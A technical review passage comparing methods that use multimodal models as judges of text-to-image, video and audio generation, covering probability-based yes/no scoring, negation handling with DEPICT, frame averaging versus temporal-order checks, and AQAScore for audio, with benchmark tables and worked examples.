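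| Human rating | Gecko, existing prompts | VQAScore, existing prompts | Gecko, skill prompts | VQAScore, skill prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Word by word | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Davidsonian questions | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Choice of two images | 72.2% | 73.1% | 78.8% | 76.5% |

Gecko is ahead in seven of the eight comparisons, mostly by a small margin. Its biggest lead in correlation is on the skill prompts when people rated the results by answering Davidsonian questions. So the form of the human rating seems to matter, but it doesn't explain the whole advantage.

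Gecko is TIFA with three changes. A language model marks each visible detail in the prompt, then writes a question for every mark so that it doesn't miss any details. Another model checks whether the prompt supports each question and answer, and the method drops the pairs that fail. The score for a question is the expected answer's share of the total probability across all possible answers.

Wiles and colleagues added these changes one at a time, using older Google models. On the existing prompts, the Pearson correlation with overall ratings rose from 0.32 to 0.34 with better coverage, to 0.42 with soft scores based on probabilities, and to 0.51 with the filter that removes bad questions. The filter therefore helped at least as much as the soft scores.

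Newer models seem to need the filter less. When Ramos and colleagues filtered the questions written by Qwen3.5-27B, results got worse on every benchmark they report for this test. The prompt did not determine the answer for at most 1.4% of the questions on any benchmark, so almost all the questions the filter could remove were useful.

### When the right answer is "No"

Ramos and colleagues use the term "fixed-Yes assumption" for treating "Yes" as the right answer to every question. The assumption fails on prompts that rule something out, such as "A bridge with no cars on it", from Wiles and colleagues. People rated all four images generated from that prompt as matching it or nearly so, and Gecko scored them between 0.91 and 0.96. The Davidsonian method gave each image 0.25 because its questions asked about cars. When people answered questions written by that method, three of the images scored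 0.5 and the fourth 0.67, so even a judge that answered every question correctly would have scored the images too low.

DEPICT, Ramos and colleagues' method, instead scores how far the model's answer from the image agrees with its answer from the prompt alone:

agreement = P(Yes | image) × P(Yes | prompt) + P(No | image) × P(No | prompt)

The formula gives the chance that both answers would be "Yes" or both would be "No" if the model drew them independently with these probabilities. When the prompt makes "Yes" certain, the formula reduces to P(Yes | image), the score under the fixed-Yes rule.

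Suppose the prompt is "a clown without a balloon". Picture A shows a clown with no balloon, and picture B a clown holding one. The model might give these probabilities:

| Question | Source | P(Yes) | P(No) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a clown? | prompt | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| | picture A | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| | picture B | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| Is there a balloon? | prompt | 0.02 | 0.97 |
| | picture A | 0.03 | 0.96 |
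| | picture B | 0.97 | 0.02 |

The fixed-Yes rule averages each picture's P(Yes) across the questions. Picture A scores (0.98 + 0.03)/2, or about 0.51, and picture B scores (0.98 + 0.97)/2, or about 0.98. The wrong picture scores much higher even though the model answered every question correctly.

Under the agreement rule, both pictures score 0.97 on the clown. On the balloon, picture A scores 0.03 × 0.02 + 0.96 × 0.97 = 0.93, and picture B scores 0.97 × 0.02 + 0.02 × 0.97 = 0.04. DEPICT then takes an average in which each question counts by how decisively the prompt answers it:

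score from the questions = sum of (weight × agreement) / sum of weights

Here the weights are nearly equal, 0.98 for the clown and 0.95 for the balloon. The final scores are 0.95 for picture A and 0.51 for picture B, so the correct picture now has the higher score.

Both terms of the formula are necessary. Ramos and colleagues also tried a rule that keeps only the product of the two "Yes" probabilities. In the example, it would give picture A 0.49 and picture B 0.50, because it gives no credit for leaving out a balloon that should be absent. The table compares the three rules on the same questions with Qwen3.5-27B, without weights. NegBench is the negation benchmark from *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (2025).

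| Rule | NegBench accuracy | Spearman correlation on GenAI-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed Yes | 19.1% | 0.546 |
| Product of the "Yes" probabilities | 66.4% | 0.624 |
| Agreement | 88.3% | 0.668 |

Adding the weights left the NegBench figure unchanged and raised the correlation to 0.671. The prompt implied "No" for only 3% of the questions on GenAI-Bench, so a small number of misread questions had probably caused much of the loss in correlation.

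The rise from 19% to 88% is due more to the fixed-Yes rule's poor performance on negation than to the benefit of asking many questions. With the same backbone, VQAScore reaches 84.7% on NegBench with just one question, because that question includes the "no" or "without" and the right answer is always "Yes".

It is evidently safer to ask each small question positively and work out the expected answer separately, as DEPICT does. Elfatairy and colleagues tested putting the negation into the question, asking judges "is the bench non-wooden?" instead of asking whether it is wooden and expecting a "No". Agreement with people fell for all eight judges, by 0.01 to 0.19 in kappa.

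This requires the expected answers to be right. For NegBench captions that contain a negation, Ramos and colleagues could check most of the expected answers automatically, and about 98% of those were correct.

### Combining one question with many

Even with the agreement rule, the separate questions had a lower correlation on GenAI-Bench (0.671) than VQAScore (0.698). DEPICT therefore includes both and averages them:

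DEPICT = (score from the questions + VQAScore) / 2

In the clown example, if VQAScore were 0.90 for picture A and 0.20 for picture B, the final scores would be 0.93 and 0.36. Ramos and colleagues chose the equal split in advance. Any weight on VQAScore between about a third and four fifths would have done better than either part alone on all three sets of human ratings.

| Benchmark | Separate questions | VQAScore | DEPICT |
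|---|---|---|---|
| GenAI-Bench | 0.671 | 0.698 | 0.720 |
| TIFA160 | 0.763 | 0.737 | 0.780 |
| RichHF-18K | 0.612 | 0.656 | 0.667 |
| Winoground group score | 65.8% | 75.5% | 74.5% |
| NegBench accuracy | 88.3% | 84.7% | 86.9% |

Averaging VQAScore with the score from the separate questions helps because the two make different mistakes. They ordered 19% of image pairs on GenAI-Bench differently. On those pairs, VQAScore was right 53% of the time and the separate questions 47%, but their average was right 60% of the time. Averaging helps only if the separate questions handle negation. An average of VQAScore and the fixed-Yes score had a correlation of 0.696 on GenAI-Bench, no better than VQAScore alone, and reached only 62.2% on NegBench.

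The gain of 0.022 over VQAScore on GenAI-Bench is small but clearly more than noise. It is larger on prompts that require an advanced skill such as counting or negation (0.040) than on the others (0.013). On TIFA160 and RichHF-18K, the differences from the best simpler method are within the margin of error.

On Winoground, the separate questions don't help. DEPICT scores one point below VQAScore, with a 95% interval from 3.8 points below to 1.3 above. Among eleven backbones, only Qwen3.8-27B showed a gain that was clearly more than noise. Winoground's captions are short and depend on how the words fit together, so there is little detail for extra questions to check, and splitting a caption into questions can lose a good deal of context.

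DEPICT also takes longer. Scoring an image on GenAI-Bench took 0.49 seconds on one current data-centre GPU, compared with 0.10 seconds for VQAScore, mainly because the model has to write the questions. With several images for one prompt, it can reuse the questions and the answers from the prompt, so each further image takes less time.

### A judge trained to ask questions

Marjit, Baiju and colleagues (2026), in *DynEval*, trained a judge specifically to ask many questions. They used a large model, Qwen3-VL-235B, to write questions about 250,000 prompt-image pairs, chosen because the images had low scores, and to rate each answer from 1 to 5. They then trained much smaller models on this output, without using human ratings. The resulting judge, DynEval, writes its own questions, including some about distorted or fused objects, and gives each a rating instead of a probability. A separate set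 of questions covers image quality.

DynEval-4B and an untrained Qwen3-VL-4B share a backbone, so they show what the training adds. These are Spearman correlations with human ratings:

| Method on Qwen3-VL-4B | GenAI-Bench | TIFA160 | RichHF-18K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many questions, fixed Yes | 0.418 | 0.667 | 0.528 |
| VQAScore | 0.628 | 0.658 | 0.607 |
| DEPICT | 0.630 | 0.691 | 0.607 |
| DynEval-4B | 0.595 | 0.802 | 0.546 |

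DynEval is far ahead on TIFA160, where people counted errors, but asking a single question without training does better on the other two sets. Marjit and colleagues report a lead over VQAScore on all three, but their VQAScore figures come from its 2024 backbone. On GenAI-Bench, DEPICT leads VQAScore by only 0.002 with the backbone used here, compared with 0.022 with Qwen3.5-27B. The gain from combining the two approaches therefore depends on the backbone.

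### Errors that more questions do not fix

DEPICT compares two answers from the same model, so an assumption that affects both can look like agreement. Suppose the prompt is "a chessboard" and the generator draws one with seven rows. Asked whether the board has eight rows, the model may answer "Yes" from both the prompt and the image because chessboards normally do. Ramos and colleagues suggest using a different backbone for each answer, which requires running two models. That would help only if the two models don't make the same assumption.

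In other cases the model misperceives the image. Ramos and colleagues describe a NegBench photograph whose correct caption is "A bottle is not shown". The model correctly inferred from the caption that there should be no bottle, but it gave a probability of about 0.7 that the photograph contained one. VQAScore made the same mistake, so averaging the two did not help, and the wrong caption, "This image features a bottle", scored 0.53 against 0.22 for the correct one. Using a second backbone only to read the caption would not have helped, because the model had already interpreted the caption correctly.

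## Does the method work for video?

A video can go wrong in ways that a single picture can't. For the prompt "a woman opens a door and walks in", a generator may draw the woman and the door correctly but have her walk in before the door opens. Her coat may change colour halfway through, or her hand may pass through the handle. A judge of video therefore has to assess motion, the order of events, consistency over time and physical plausibility. The prompt specifies the order of events, so getting it wrong is a failure of prompt alignment. The errors with the coat and hand are closer to quality problems, since the prompt doesn't mention either.

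The judge usually gets only some of the frames. *VAR-Q* (2026), a paper on running video generators with less memory, divides each clip into 12 equal segments and gives the judge the middle frame of each. The frames are about 0.42 seconds apart in a 5-second clip and 2.5 seconds apart in a 30-second clip. In the longer clip, a ball could fall off a table and roll out of view between two frames, so none of the judge's frames would show the fall.

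### Averaging over frames

The simplest way to score a video with an image judge is to ask the usual question about each of N frames and average the yes-probabilities:

video score = [P("Yes" | frame 1, question) + … + P("Yes" | frame N, question)] / N

Suppose the prompt is "a door opens", and four frames show the door closed, ajar, half open and wide open. If their yes-probabilities are 0.10, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.45, the video's score is their average, 0.45. Played backwards, the clip shows a door closing, but it still scores 0.45 because it contains the same four frames. A better backbone can't fix this, because an average doesn't depend on the order of the frames.

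Averaging also misses inconsistency. If a cat is black in the first half of a clip and white in the second, every frame still matches "a cat walks across a lawn". Averaging can also score a clip too low when the prompt asks for a short event. If a glass breaks in the last half second, as the prompt asked, most frames show an intact glass and pull the score down.

In 2024, Lin and colleagues extended VQAScore to video using frame averaging. They compared it with a question-answering method based on GPT-4V, using clips that people had rated from 1 to 5.

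| Method | Pairwise accuracy | Pearson | Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 59.9% | 0.343 | 0.236 |
| Question answering with GPT-4V | 61.4% | 0.486 | 0.360 |
| VQAScore, LLaVA-1.5 | 63.7% | 0.449 | 0.314 |
| VQAScore, InstructBLIP | 65.8% | 0.465 | 0.358 |
| VQAScore, CLIP-FlanT5 | 66.5% | 0.491 | 0.371 |

VQAScore's advantage over the GPT-4V method on video is less clear when correlation is considered alongside pairwise accuracy. Its best version led by 5.1 points in pairwise accuracy, but the two methods had nearly the same Pearson correlation. With the other two backbones, VQAScore was ahead on pairwise accuracy but behind on both correlations.

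Four frames per clip worked almost as well as the 36 the benchmark supplied. This probably means that the ratings depended mostly on what was in the scene, or that the method could make little use of the extra frames. Lin and colleagues list motion among the things VQAScore does not evaluate.

### UVE

Newer models take all the frames as one sequence, so their yes-probability can depend on the order of the frames. *UVE* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests how well this works, using 18 multimodal models and 15 aspects of video. Its dataset has 1,230 videos of about five seconds each, mostly from eight generators, and 4,042 preferences between pairs. For each pair and aspect, the annotator chose whether the first was better, the second was better, both were good or both were bad.

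The researchers annotated the pairs themselves and kept only those they felt confident about. When three other people labelled a sample, agreement was high, with a Fleiss' kappa (the counterpart of Cohen's kappa for several raters) of 0.80.

The models judged the videos in two ways. In single rating, the model answered a question about one video, and the video's score was the probability of a positive word normalised against that of a negative word, by default "yes" and "no". In direct comparison, the model received both videos and wrote one of the four options.

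Single ratings earned credit on a pair if the better video scored higher. Full credit required both scores to be above 0.8 if people called both videos good, and below 0.4 if they called both bad. Scores on the wrong side of these thresholds earned partial credit. The table gives the results in percent for InternVL-2.5-78B, which had the highest average single-rating result of the open models. Random answers would get about 49% for single ratings and 25% for direct comparison, so the first column of figures is not comparable with the other two.

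| Aspect | Single rating | Direct comparison | People, direct comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject motion | 86.6 | 57.7 | 85.3 |
| Camera motion | 82.4 | 41.2 | 87.3 |
| Change in light and colour | 91.6 | 61.5 | 85.3 |
| Overall amount of change | 84.3 | 43.1 | 87.3 |
| Technical quality | 84.0 | 62.9 | 92.0 |
| Aesthetic quality | 82.3 | 71.4 | 91.3 |
| Correct structure of subjects | 67.2 | 27.1 | 88.0 |
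| Overall quality of frames | 72.8 | 54.7 | 90.0 |
| Consistent appearance | 65.2 | 47.8 | 90.0 |
| Natural motion | 61.8 | 33.8 | 78.7 |
| Absence of flickering | 88.4 | 70.9 | 92.0 |
| Overall quality over time | 61.5 | 45.2 | 88.0 |
| Appearance matches prompt | 95.5 | 76.6 | 92.0 |
| Motion matches prompt | 79.3 | 55.6 | 84.7 |
| Overall match with prompt | 87.4 | 67.7 | 88.0 |

The single ratings were good at measuring how much moved and whether the right things appeared. They were weaker on whether the motion matched the prompt, and much weaker on whether it looked natural, where 8 of the 17 models with single ratings did worse than chance. Defects such as a hand with six fingers were also hard to judge.

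Two older models, Video-LLaVA and VideoChat2, judged natural motion better than the much larger Qwen2-VL-72B. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the older models' encoders, which process video as a whole instead of frame by frame. But InternVL-2.5-78B, which has an image encoder, did better than both older models.

When comparing pairs directly, people averaged 88.0% and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 54.6%. The gap may be somewhat smaller on ordinary pairs, because the annotators had discarded pairs they found hard to decide. There is no human figure for single ratings, so those results don't show how far the yes-probabilities fall short of people.

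Scores for whole generators also partly matched human judgments. For quality over time, Qwen2-VL-72B gave real footage an average of 0.780, HunyuanVideo 0.771, Movie Gen Video 0.747 and Open-Sora 1.2 0.597. People judged clips from Movie Gen better or equally good in 96.6% of comparisons, those from HunyuanVideo in 86.6% and those from Open-Sora in 1.5%. The model agreed with people in putting Open-Sora last, but it scored HunyuanVideo above Movie Gen and only 0.009 below real footage.

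### Written ratings and probabilities on the same video model

Wang and colleagues also asked four of the models to write a rating from 0 to 100. For all four, the written ratings agreed with people's judgments less well than the probabilities did, and the gap was large for Qwen2-VL-7B, the model they examined most closely. Ties may explain part of the gap, because a model gets no credit under their measure for giving the same rating to two videos that people did not consider equal. They didn't test whether asking for reasoning first would have improved the written ratings.

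The choice of scoring words mattered less. With Qwen2-VL-7B, "good" and "bad" worked better for judging visual quality, while "yes" and "no" worked better for judging the amount of motion. Using the better pair for each aspect gave the best overall result for this model but hardly helped stronger models.

The method did much worse when the question was negative. When Wang and colleagues asked Qwen2-VL-7B whether a video was bad and reversed the scoring to match, its result for overall alignment fell from 85.4% to 16.9%. A result so far below chance suggests that the model often gave "yes" a higher probability for the better match, as if the question were still positive.

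A model can also rate two videos separately instead of comparing them directly. Under Wang and colleagues' rule, videos that score 0.92 and 0.90 count as equally good, but a video that scores 0.92 is better than one that scores 0.70. This worked much better than direct comparison for the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, but made little or no difference for the 72- and 78-billion-parameter ones. Smaller models probably have more trouble keeping two videos apart in one input.

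All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and there seem to be few, if any, 2026 studies that measure how well written ratings and token probabilities from the same video model agree with people. Researchers do still use the probabilities. Huang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *MSBench*, have Qwen3.8-27B judge videos made of several shots. They score yes/no questions by the normalised yes-probability, and ratings from 1 to 5 by weighting each number by its probability:

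expected rating = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + 3 × P(3) + 4 × P(4) + 5 × P(5)

If the model gives a probability of 0.6 to "4" and 0.4 to "5", the score is the weighted average, 4.4, while the written rating would be 4. Huang and colleagues describe such scores as more stable and useful for breaking ties. Their ranking of 14 generators had a Spearman correlation of 0.87 with human preferences. But the ranking combines 11 measures, several of which come from other kinds of model, so the correlation doesn't show how much the probabilities contributed.

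### Training a judge for physical plausibility

A video can match its prompt and still be physically impossible. In a video for the prompt "water pouring into a glass", the water may flow in while the level stays the same. In *VideoPhy*, Bansal, Lin and colleagues (2024) had people label videos of solids and liquids interacting, with one 0 or 1 label for matching the prompt and another for physical plausibility. The best of the 12 generators produced videos that passed on both for only 39.6% of the prompts.

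They then used the labels to train a judge, VideoCon-Physics, by fine-tuning VideoCon to answer "Yes" or "No" about each property. VideoCon is a 7-billion-parameter model that some of the same researchers had trained to check whether real videos match their captions. The probability of "Yes" is the score. On new prompts, the judge's AUROC was 9 points higher than Gemini 1.5 Pro's for alignment and 15 points higher for physical plausibility. Bansal and colleagues also found that the judge worked on videos from generators not in its training data.

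VideoCon-Physics did less well in Wang and colleagues' test, which used newer generators. It scored 68.7% on overall alignment, compared with 85.4% for Qwen2-VL-7B, a model of the same size without training for the task. On natural motion, VideoCon-Physics scored 53.4%, not far above chance. Benchmark drift may explain this too, but VideoCon-Physics also has an older backbone and was trained on a narrower question than whether motion is natural.

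*VideoPhy-2* (2025) introduced a successor trained on more data, including labels for specific physical rules. *PhysVid* (2026) used both evaluators to score a new 1.7-billion-parameter generator, which got 0.32 for physical plausibility on the first benchmark, compared with 0.24 for a model eight times its size.

### Judges that write a rating

Written ratings remain common for video. In *FIRM-Video* (2026), for example, the judge receives the frames in order, gives brief reasons and then writes a whole number from 1 to 5. *Video-Bench* (2025) found that GPT-4o often gave every video the same middling score when asked directly to rate visual quality, and it uses two methods to counter this.

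To assess quality, the judge rates several videos generated from the same prompt together, using each as a reference for the others. This raised the average Spearman correlation with human ratings from 0.561 to 0.620, but a video's rating can depend on which others are in the batch. To assess alignment, GPT-4o first describes the video. A smaller text model then writes questions about the description and the prompt, and GPT-4o answers them from the video before giving a rating. The questions raised the correlation for the overall match with the prompt from 0.671 to 0.732.

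With both remedies, the judge's agreement with people averaged a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.50, close to the 0.52 among people. In three runs with identical settings, the judge gave only 67% of the videos the same image-quality rating each time, although the differences were mostly small. *Video-Bench* did not test token probabilities.

In *GRADEO*, Mou, Xia and colleagues (2025) instead trained a judge to reason before giving a rating. Annotators rated 3,300 videos and explained their ratings, and GPT-4o rewrote the explanations as four steps: a plan, a description of the video, an analysis and a final rating from 1 to 5. The team then fine-tuned Qwen2-VL-7B on these rewritten explanations. The model's ratings had an average Spearman correlation of 0.692 with people's across seven aspects, including alignment and common sense. The correlation was 0.538 when the team fine-tuned the same model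 to write only the rating, and 0.512 without fine-tuning.

The reasoning evidently helped, but the test set had only 340 videos, or about 50 per aspect. Mou and colleagues also evaluated only the number the judge wrote, so their experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement they could have gotten by training a judge on ratings alone and reading its probabilities.

Rating one video at a time may also be a disadvantage in itself. *RAVEN-Eval* (2026) compared a judge's rankings of video generators with a human ranking. The Spearman correlation was 0.872 when the judge compared pairs using criteria written for the task, 0.754 when it compared pairs without criteria, and 0.672 when it used criteria to rate each video separately.

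### Checking the order of events

An evaluator can also check the order of events explicitly. *Towards World Simulator* (2024) does this in an early benchmark for physical plausibility. The benchmark finds the frame that best matches a key event, such as an egg breaking on a rock, tests that frame with questions, and then checks whether the events happen in the right order.

Do, Le and colleagues (2026), in *FVScore*, developed a more general method. A multimodal model turns the prompt into small statements, and adds others that the prompt leaves unstated, for example that a box should not change size. Models and specialised tools, such as detectors, then estimate how well each statement holds at successive moments. The method reduces each series of estimates to one score with a rule:

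- "Always" takes the average over the clip.
- "Eventually" takes the highest value.
- "Until" checks whether one thing happens or holds before another.

Suppose a guard has to tap a badge before a door opens, and the estimates for four moments are these:

| Statement | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The guard taps the badge | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| The door is open | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

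Reversing the clip changes neither the averages nor the highest values. A simple ordering rule could take the highest estimate for the tap up to the moment the door is first open. This rule gives 0.90 for the original clip and 0.05 for the reversed clip, because there the door is open from the start.

Do and colleagues tested the method on FVBench, their own set of 400 videos with complex sequences of events, and on older videos of single events from EvalCrafter. The table gives Pearson correlations with human ratings of alignment. The written verdicts come from Gemini 3 Flash, which combined several answers per video.

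| Method | FVBench | EvalCrafter |
|---|---|---|
| Written judge | 0.360 | 0.691 |
| Best other method in each test | 0.408 | 0.700 |
| FVScore without the final filter | 0.550 | 0.693 |
| FVScore | 0.579 | 0.734 |

The final filter uses examples from other videos with human ratings to drop statements whose violation people probably wouldn't notice. Without this filter, the method keeps most of its lead for alignment on FVBench but loses most of its lead for physical plausibility, where its correlation falls from 0.558 to 0.326. The best other method reaches 0.294 for physical plausibility.

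One of Do and colleagues' tests roughly measures how much frame averaging reduces performance. When they replaced all the rules with a plain average over time and left out the final filter, the correlation for alignment fell from 0.550 to 0.183 on FVBench, but only from 0.558 to 0.535 on VideoFeedback, which has simpler videos. Not all of the drop on FVBench comes from ignoring order, since averaging also penalises short events. Still, the results suggest that averaging is adequate for simple clips and a poor choice for prompts that describe a sequence.

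Sampling more frames did not reliably help. With four times as many frames, the correlation rose slightly on VideoFeedback but fell from 0.550 to 0.277 on FVBench, because blurred frames made objects seem to disappear and produced false violations. The method is also slow, averaging 23 model calls per video. Because "Always" is an average, a brief but serious error can have little effect on the score.

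Huang and colleagues check timing more simply, using prompts that specify each shot. They link each yes/no question to the shots where the event it asks about should appear, and ask it about both those shots and the whole video. An event in the wrong shot does not get full credit, but two events in the wrong order within one shot can still get full credit unless a question asks about their order.

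## Does the method work for audio?

A judge of generated sound has to check which events occur, in what order, and which attribute belongs to which source. If the prompt is "a dog barks before a car engine starts", a clip with the engine first has the right events in the wrong order. If the prompt is "a woman laughs while a baby cries", the generator may have the baby laugh and the woman cry. Simultaneous sounds are also combined in a single waveform, so the judge has to distinguish them before it can match each one to its source.

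### AQAScore

*AQAScore* (Kuan, Chang and Lee, 2026) applies the yes-probability method to audio. The model receives the clip and the question "Does the audio contain the sound events described by the text", followed by the prompt. The score is the normalised yes-probability, P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)). The instructions tell the model to judge only by what it hears and not to assume that an unclear sound is present.

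An earlier metric with the same name, used in *SCORE* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2025), is the plain probability of "yes" from Audio Flamingo 3, an open audio model. The paper did not compare it with human ratings. Ordinary output from the paper's generator already averaged 90%, so the metric had little room to show improvement.

Kuan and colleagues ran their version on five open models: Qwen2.5-Omni with 3 and 7 billion parameters, and the base, reasoning and chat versions of Audio Flamingo 3. They compared it with two kinds of written verdict from the same models. In the first, a direct rating, the model heard the clip and wrote a number on the scale the human raters had used. In the second, the model heard the clip and wrote a detailed description of it, which was then rated, without the audio, on how well it matched the prompt.

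The human ratings came from two datasets of generated audio, RELATE (0 to 10) and PAM (1 to 5). These are the Spearman correlations with them:

| Backbone | RELATE, yes-probability | RELATE, direct rating | RELATE, description first | PAM, yes-probability | PAM, direct rating | PAM, description first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 0.556 | 0.397 | 0.409 | 0.589 | 0.395 | 0.429 |
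| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 0.453 | 0.260 | 0.373 | 0.560 | 0.367 | 0.428 |
| Audio Flamingo 3, base | 0.508 | 0.361 | 0.296 | 0.538 | 0.210 | 0.465 |
| Audio Flamingo 3, reasoning | 0.474 | 0.122 | 0.169 | 0.587 | 0.053 | 0.030 |
| Audio Flamingo 3, chat | 0.389 | 0.155 | 0.236 | 0.435 | 0.037 | 0.410 |

The yes-probability did best with every model on both datasets. Most of the yes-probabilities beat the best version of CLAPScore, which reached 0.432 on RELATE and 0.477 on PAM, while all the written verdicts scored below it. Written ratings from Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose token probabilities Kuan and colleagues could not get, reached 0.388 on RELATE and 0.293 on PAM. Asking the models for brief reasons along with their ratings made no noticeable difference.

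The two methods in this comparison differ in the question asked ("how well does this match" or "does this contain") as well as in how the answer is read. The direct rating did worse even though it had the advantage of using the raters' own scale. The size of the gain depends on the measure. With Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on PAM, the Pearson correlation was 0.518 for the yes-probability and 0.450 for the direct rating, a much smaller gap than in the Spearman correlations.

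A newer backbone, Qwen3-Omni, did not clearly help. *Resonate* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used it to compute the same score on PAM. The Pearson correlation rose to 0.575, but the Spearman correlation was practically unchanged at 0.586.

*CAF-Score* (2026) found that audio models asked to grade captions often wrote the same number for several candidates. To separate them, it weights each possible digit by its probability, much as Huang and colleagues do with ratings of video. Two captions that both got a written 0.85 might then score 0.876 and 0.851. Kuan and colleagues did not try this, so their results don't show how a rating read from probabilities would compare with a yes-probability.

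### Why the written verdicts landed at chance on Baton

The Baton dataset has clips that people marked as preferred or rejected, for prompts with two or three sound events. With Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the yes-probability had an AUROC of 0.69 for two events and 0.65 for three. The written verdict here was a single word, "Preferred" or "Rejected", and its AUROC was 0.50 in both cases for all five models.

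A two-way verdict has an AUROC of 0.50 when the judge accepts the same share of good clips as of bad ones. This happens most simply when the judge gives nearly every clip the same answer. The model was instructed to reject a clip if any described event was missing, unclear or incorrect, so it might have rejected almost everything if it was cautious, though a bias towards yes might have made it accept almost everything instead. Kuan and colleagues don't report which happened.

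Even when the model gives every clip the same written verdict, its probabilities may still rank the clips fairly well, because they can differ from clip to clip. Ratings on a scale with more levels can also be near chance if the model uses only one or two of the levels.

The yes-probability also did better than the written verdict at picking the better of two clips for the same prompt. Kuan and colleagues tested both methods with Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on Baton's two-event pairs. Comparing the yes-probabilities for each clip, scored separately, identified the clip that people preferred in 71.0% of pairs. Giving the model both clips and having it write its choice did so in 55.8%. On pairs from RELATE whose human ratings were more than two points apart, the figures were 77.6% and 61.0%.

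The lead over CLAPScore on those RELATE pairs is too small to mean much. The best CLAPScore got 76.0%, and the published percentages imply about 420 pairs in total, so the lead is roughly seven pairs.

### Order and attributes

CompA is a test like Winoground, but with audio clips instead of pictures. One part varies the order of events, and the other varies which sound source has which attribute. The table gives the scores in percent.

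| Method | Order, text | Order, audio | Order, group | Attribute, text | Attribute, audio | Attribute, group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-probability, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 67.0 | 52.0 | 45.8 | 44.2 | 37.1 | 24.9 |
| Yes-probability, Audio Flamingo 3 base | 51.0 | 42.5 | 32.3 | 41.3 | 33.7 | 18.9 |
| CLAP model trained for this kind of test | 40.7 | 35.6 | 33.9 | 44.3 | 22.5 | 15.1 |
| Best ordinary CLAPScore | 21.5 | 9.3 | 4.5 | 37.1 | 17.3 | 11.2 |

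The best judge handles order much better than ordinary CLAPScore does, but it still fails more than half of the order examples and three quarters of the attribute ones. If a generator swaps the laughing woman and the crying baby, AQAScore may well miss it. Choosing the right clip for a caption was harder than choosing the right caption for a clip, and people who compare generators need to choose between clips. Kuan and colleagues did not test written verdicts on CompA, so these results show an advantage over embeddings but not whether the yes/no probability improves on a written verdict.

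### Question wording

Kuan and colleagues repeated the tests with eight other wordings and concluded that the choice of wording has a relatively limited effect. This seems right for agreement with ratings, at least with Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, whose Spearman correlation stayed between 0.516 and 0.565 on RELATE and between 0.556 and 0.602 on PAM. Putting quotation marks around the prompt made almost no difference.

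Scores on the order test vary more with the question's wording. Asking "Can the sound events … be heard in this audio?" lowered the same model's group score from 45.8% to 35.5%, and this wording gave the worst group score on order with all five models. Perhaps "can be heard" leads the model to judge whether the sounds are present rather than their order. None of the nine wordings mentions order, so asking about it directly might work better.

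### Choosing between captions

The advantage over written verdicts largely disappears when the judge has one clip and must choose between two captions. FENSE and BRACE are benchmarks of this kind, built on two collections of captioned recordings, AudioCaps and Clotho. One part of BRACE tests hallucination, with a caption in which a noun has been replaced by something that isn't in the recording. These are the accuracies in percent:

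| Benchmark | Yes-probability, 3B | Written choice, 3B | Yes-probability, 7B | Written choice, 7B | Best CLAPScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FENSE, AudioCaps | 73.8 | 84.6 | 84.1 | 78.6 | 80.4 |
| FENSE, Clotho | 66.2 | 74.3 | 76.1 | 73.6 | 70.7 |
| BRACE, AudioCaps | 69.4 | 70.5 | 69.5 | 69.9 | 73.0 |
| BRACE, Clotho | 69.1 | 68.8 | 65.2 | 71.0 | 68.0 |
| BRACE hallucination, AudioCaps | 98.3 | 94.9 | 98.7 | 97.2 | 91.8 |
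| BRACE hallucination, Clotho | 97.1 | 95.4 | 98.0 | 97.7 | 82.2 |

On FENSE, the smaller Qwen model did better with a written choice and the larger one did better with the yes-probability. On the main part of BRACE, CLAPScore did best on AudioCaps and the larger model's written choice did best on Clotho. The yes-probability did best only on hallucinations, where one caption is plainly false.

Part of the explanation is that people seem to have been judging how natural the captions were. AQAScore preferred "Man speaks, engine starts, then more speech, silence, clicking" to "A man speaks and runs a machine", while people preferred the second. Both captions may be accurate, and a question about which events occur gives no reason to favour the more natural one. This matters less for generated audio, where different clips are compared against the same prompt.

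The wording of the question also matters far more here, because the question asks whether the first caption describes the sound better than the second. Across six wordings, the smaller model's accuracy on the AudioCaps part of FENSE ranged from 56.5% to 85.0%. On the AudioCaps hallucinations, it ranged from 16.1% to 98.3% across seven wordings. The larger model was much steadier. The main BRACE figures are also uncertain. With the default comparison, the paper's list of wordings gives the larger model 71.8% on Clotho, but the main results give 65.2%, and the paper does not explain the difference.

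### The chat-tuned model

The chat version of Audio Flamingo 3 gave worse yes-probabilities than the base model. Its Pearson correlation on RELATE was 0.300, compared with 0.475 for the base model, and its text score on CompA's order test was 24%, about what guessing would give, compared with 51%. Kuan and colleagues suggest that tuning a model for conversation may collapse its probability distribution, leaving too little gradation between confident answers.

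They did not examine the distributions. A collapse that only pushed scores towards 0 and 1 would lower the Pearson correlation but leave the order intact, so it can't fully explain the result, because the Spearman correlation also fell, from 0.508 to 0.389. The chat version's written ratings were also worse than the base model's, so the tuning may have damaged its judgement of sound more generally. On pairs of clips for the same prompt, however, it was nearly as accurate as the base model, at 72.1% against 73.6%. This result is a good reason to test the exact version of a model that will do the judging.

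### Sound with video

Some generators now produce video with a soundtrack, and the two main studies of judges for this output both use written verdicts. In *Omni-Judge*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026) had Sora 2 and Veo 3 each generate clips for 300 prompts. Six doctoral students rated the clips from 1 to 5 on nine aspects. The judge, Qwen3-Omni, gets a separate instruction for each aspect and only the inputs needed to rate it. To rate how pleasant the audio is, for example, it gets only the sound. It writes out its reasoning and then a whole number from 1 to 5.

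For each aspect, the table compares the method's Spearman correlations with those of the best conventional metric, such as an embedding similarity or a specialised detector of timing errors.

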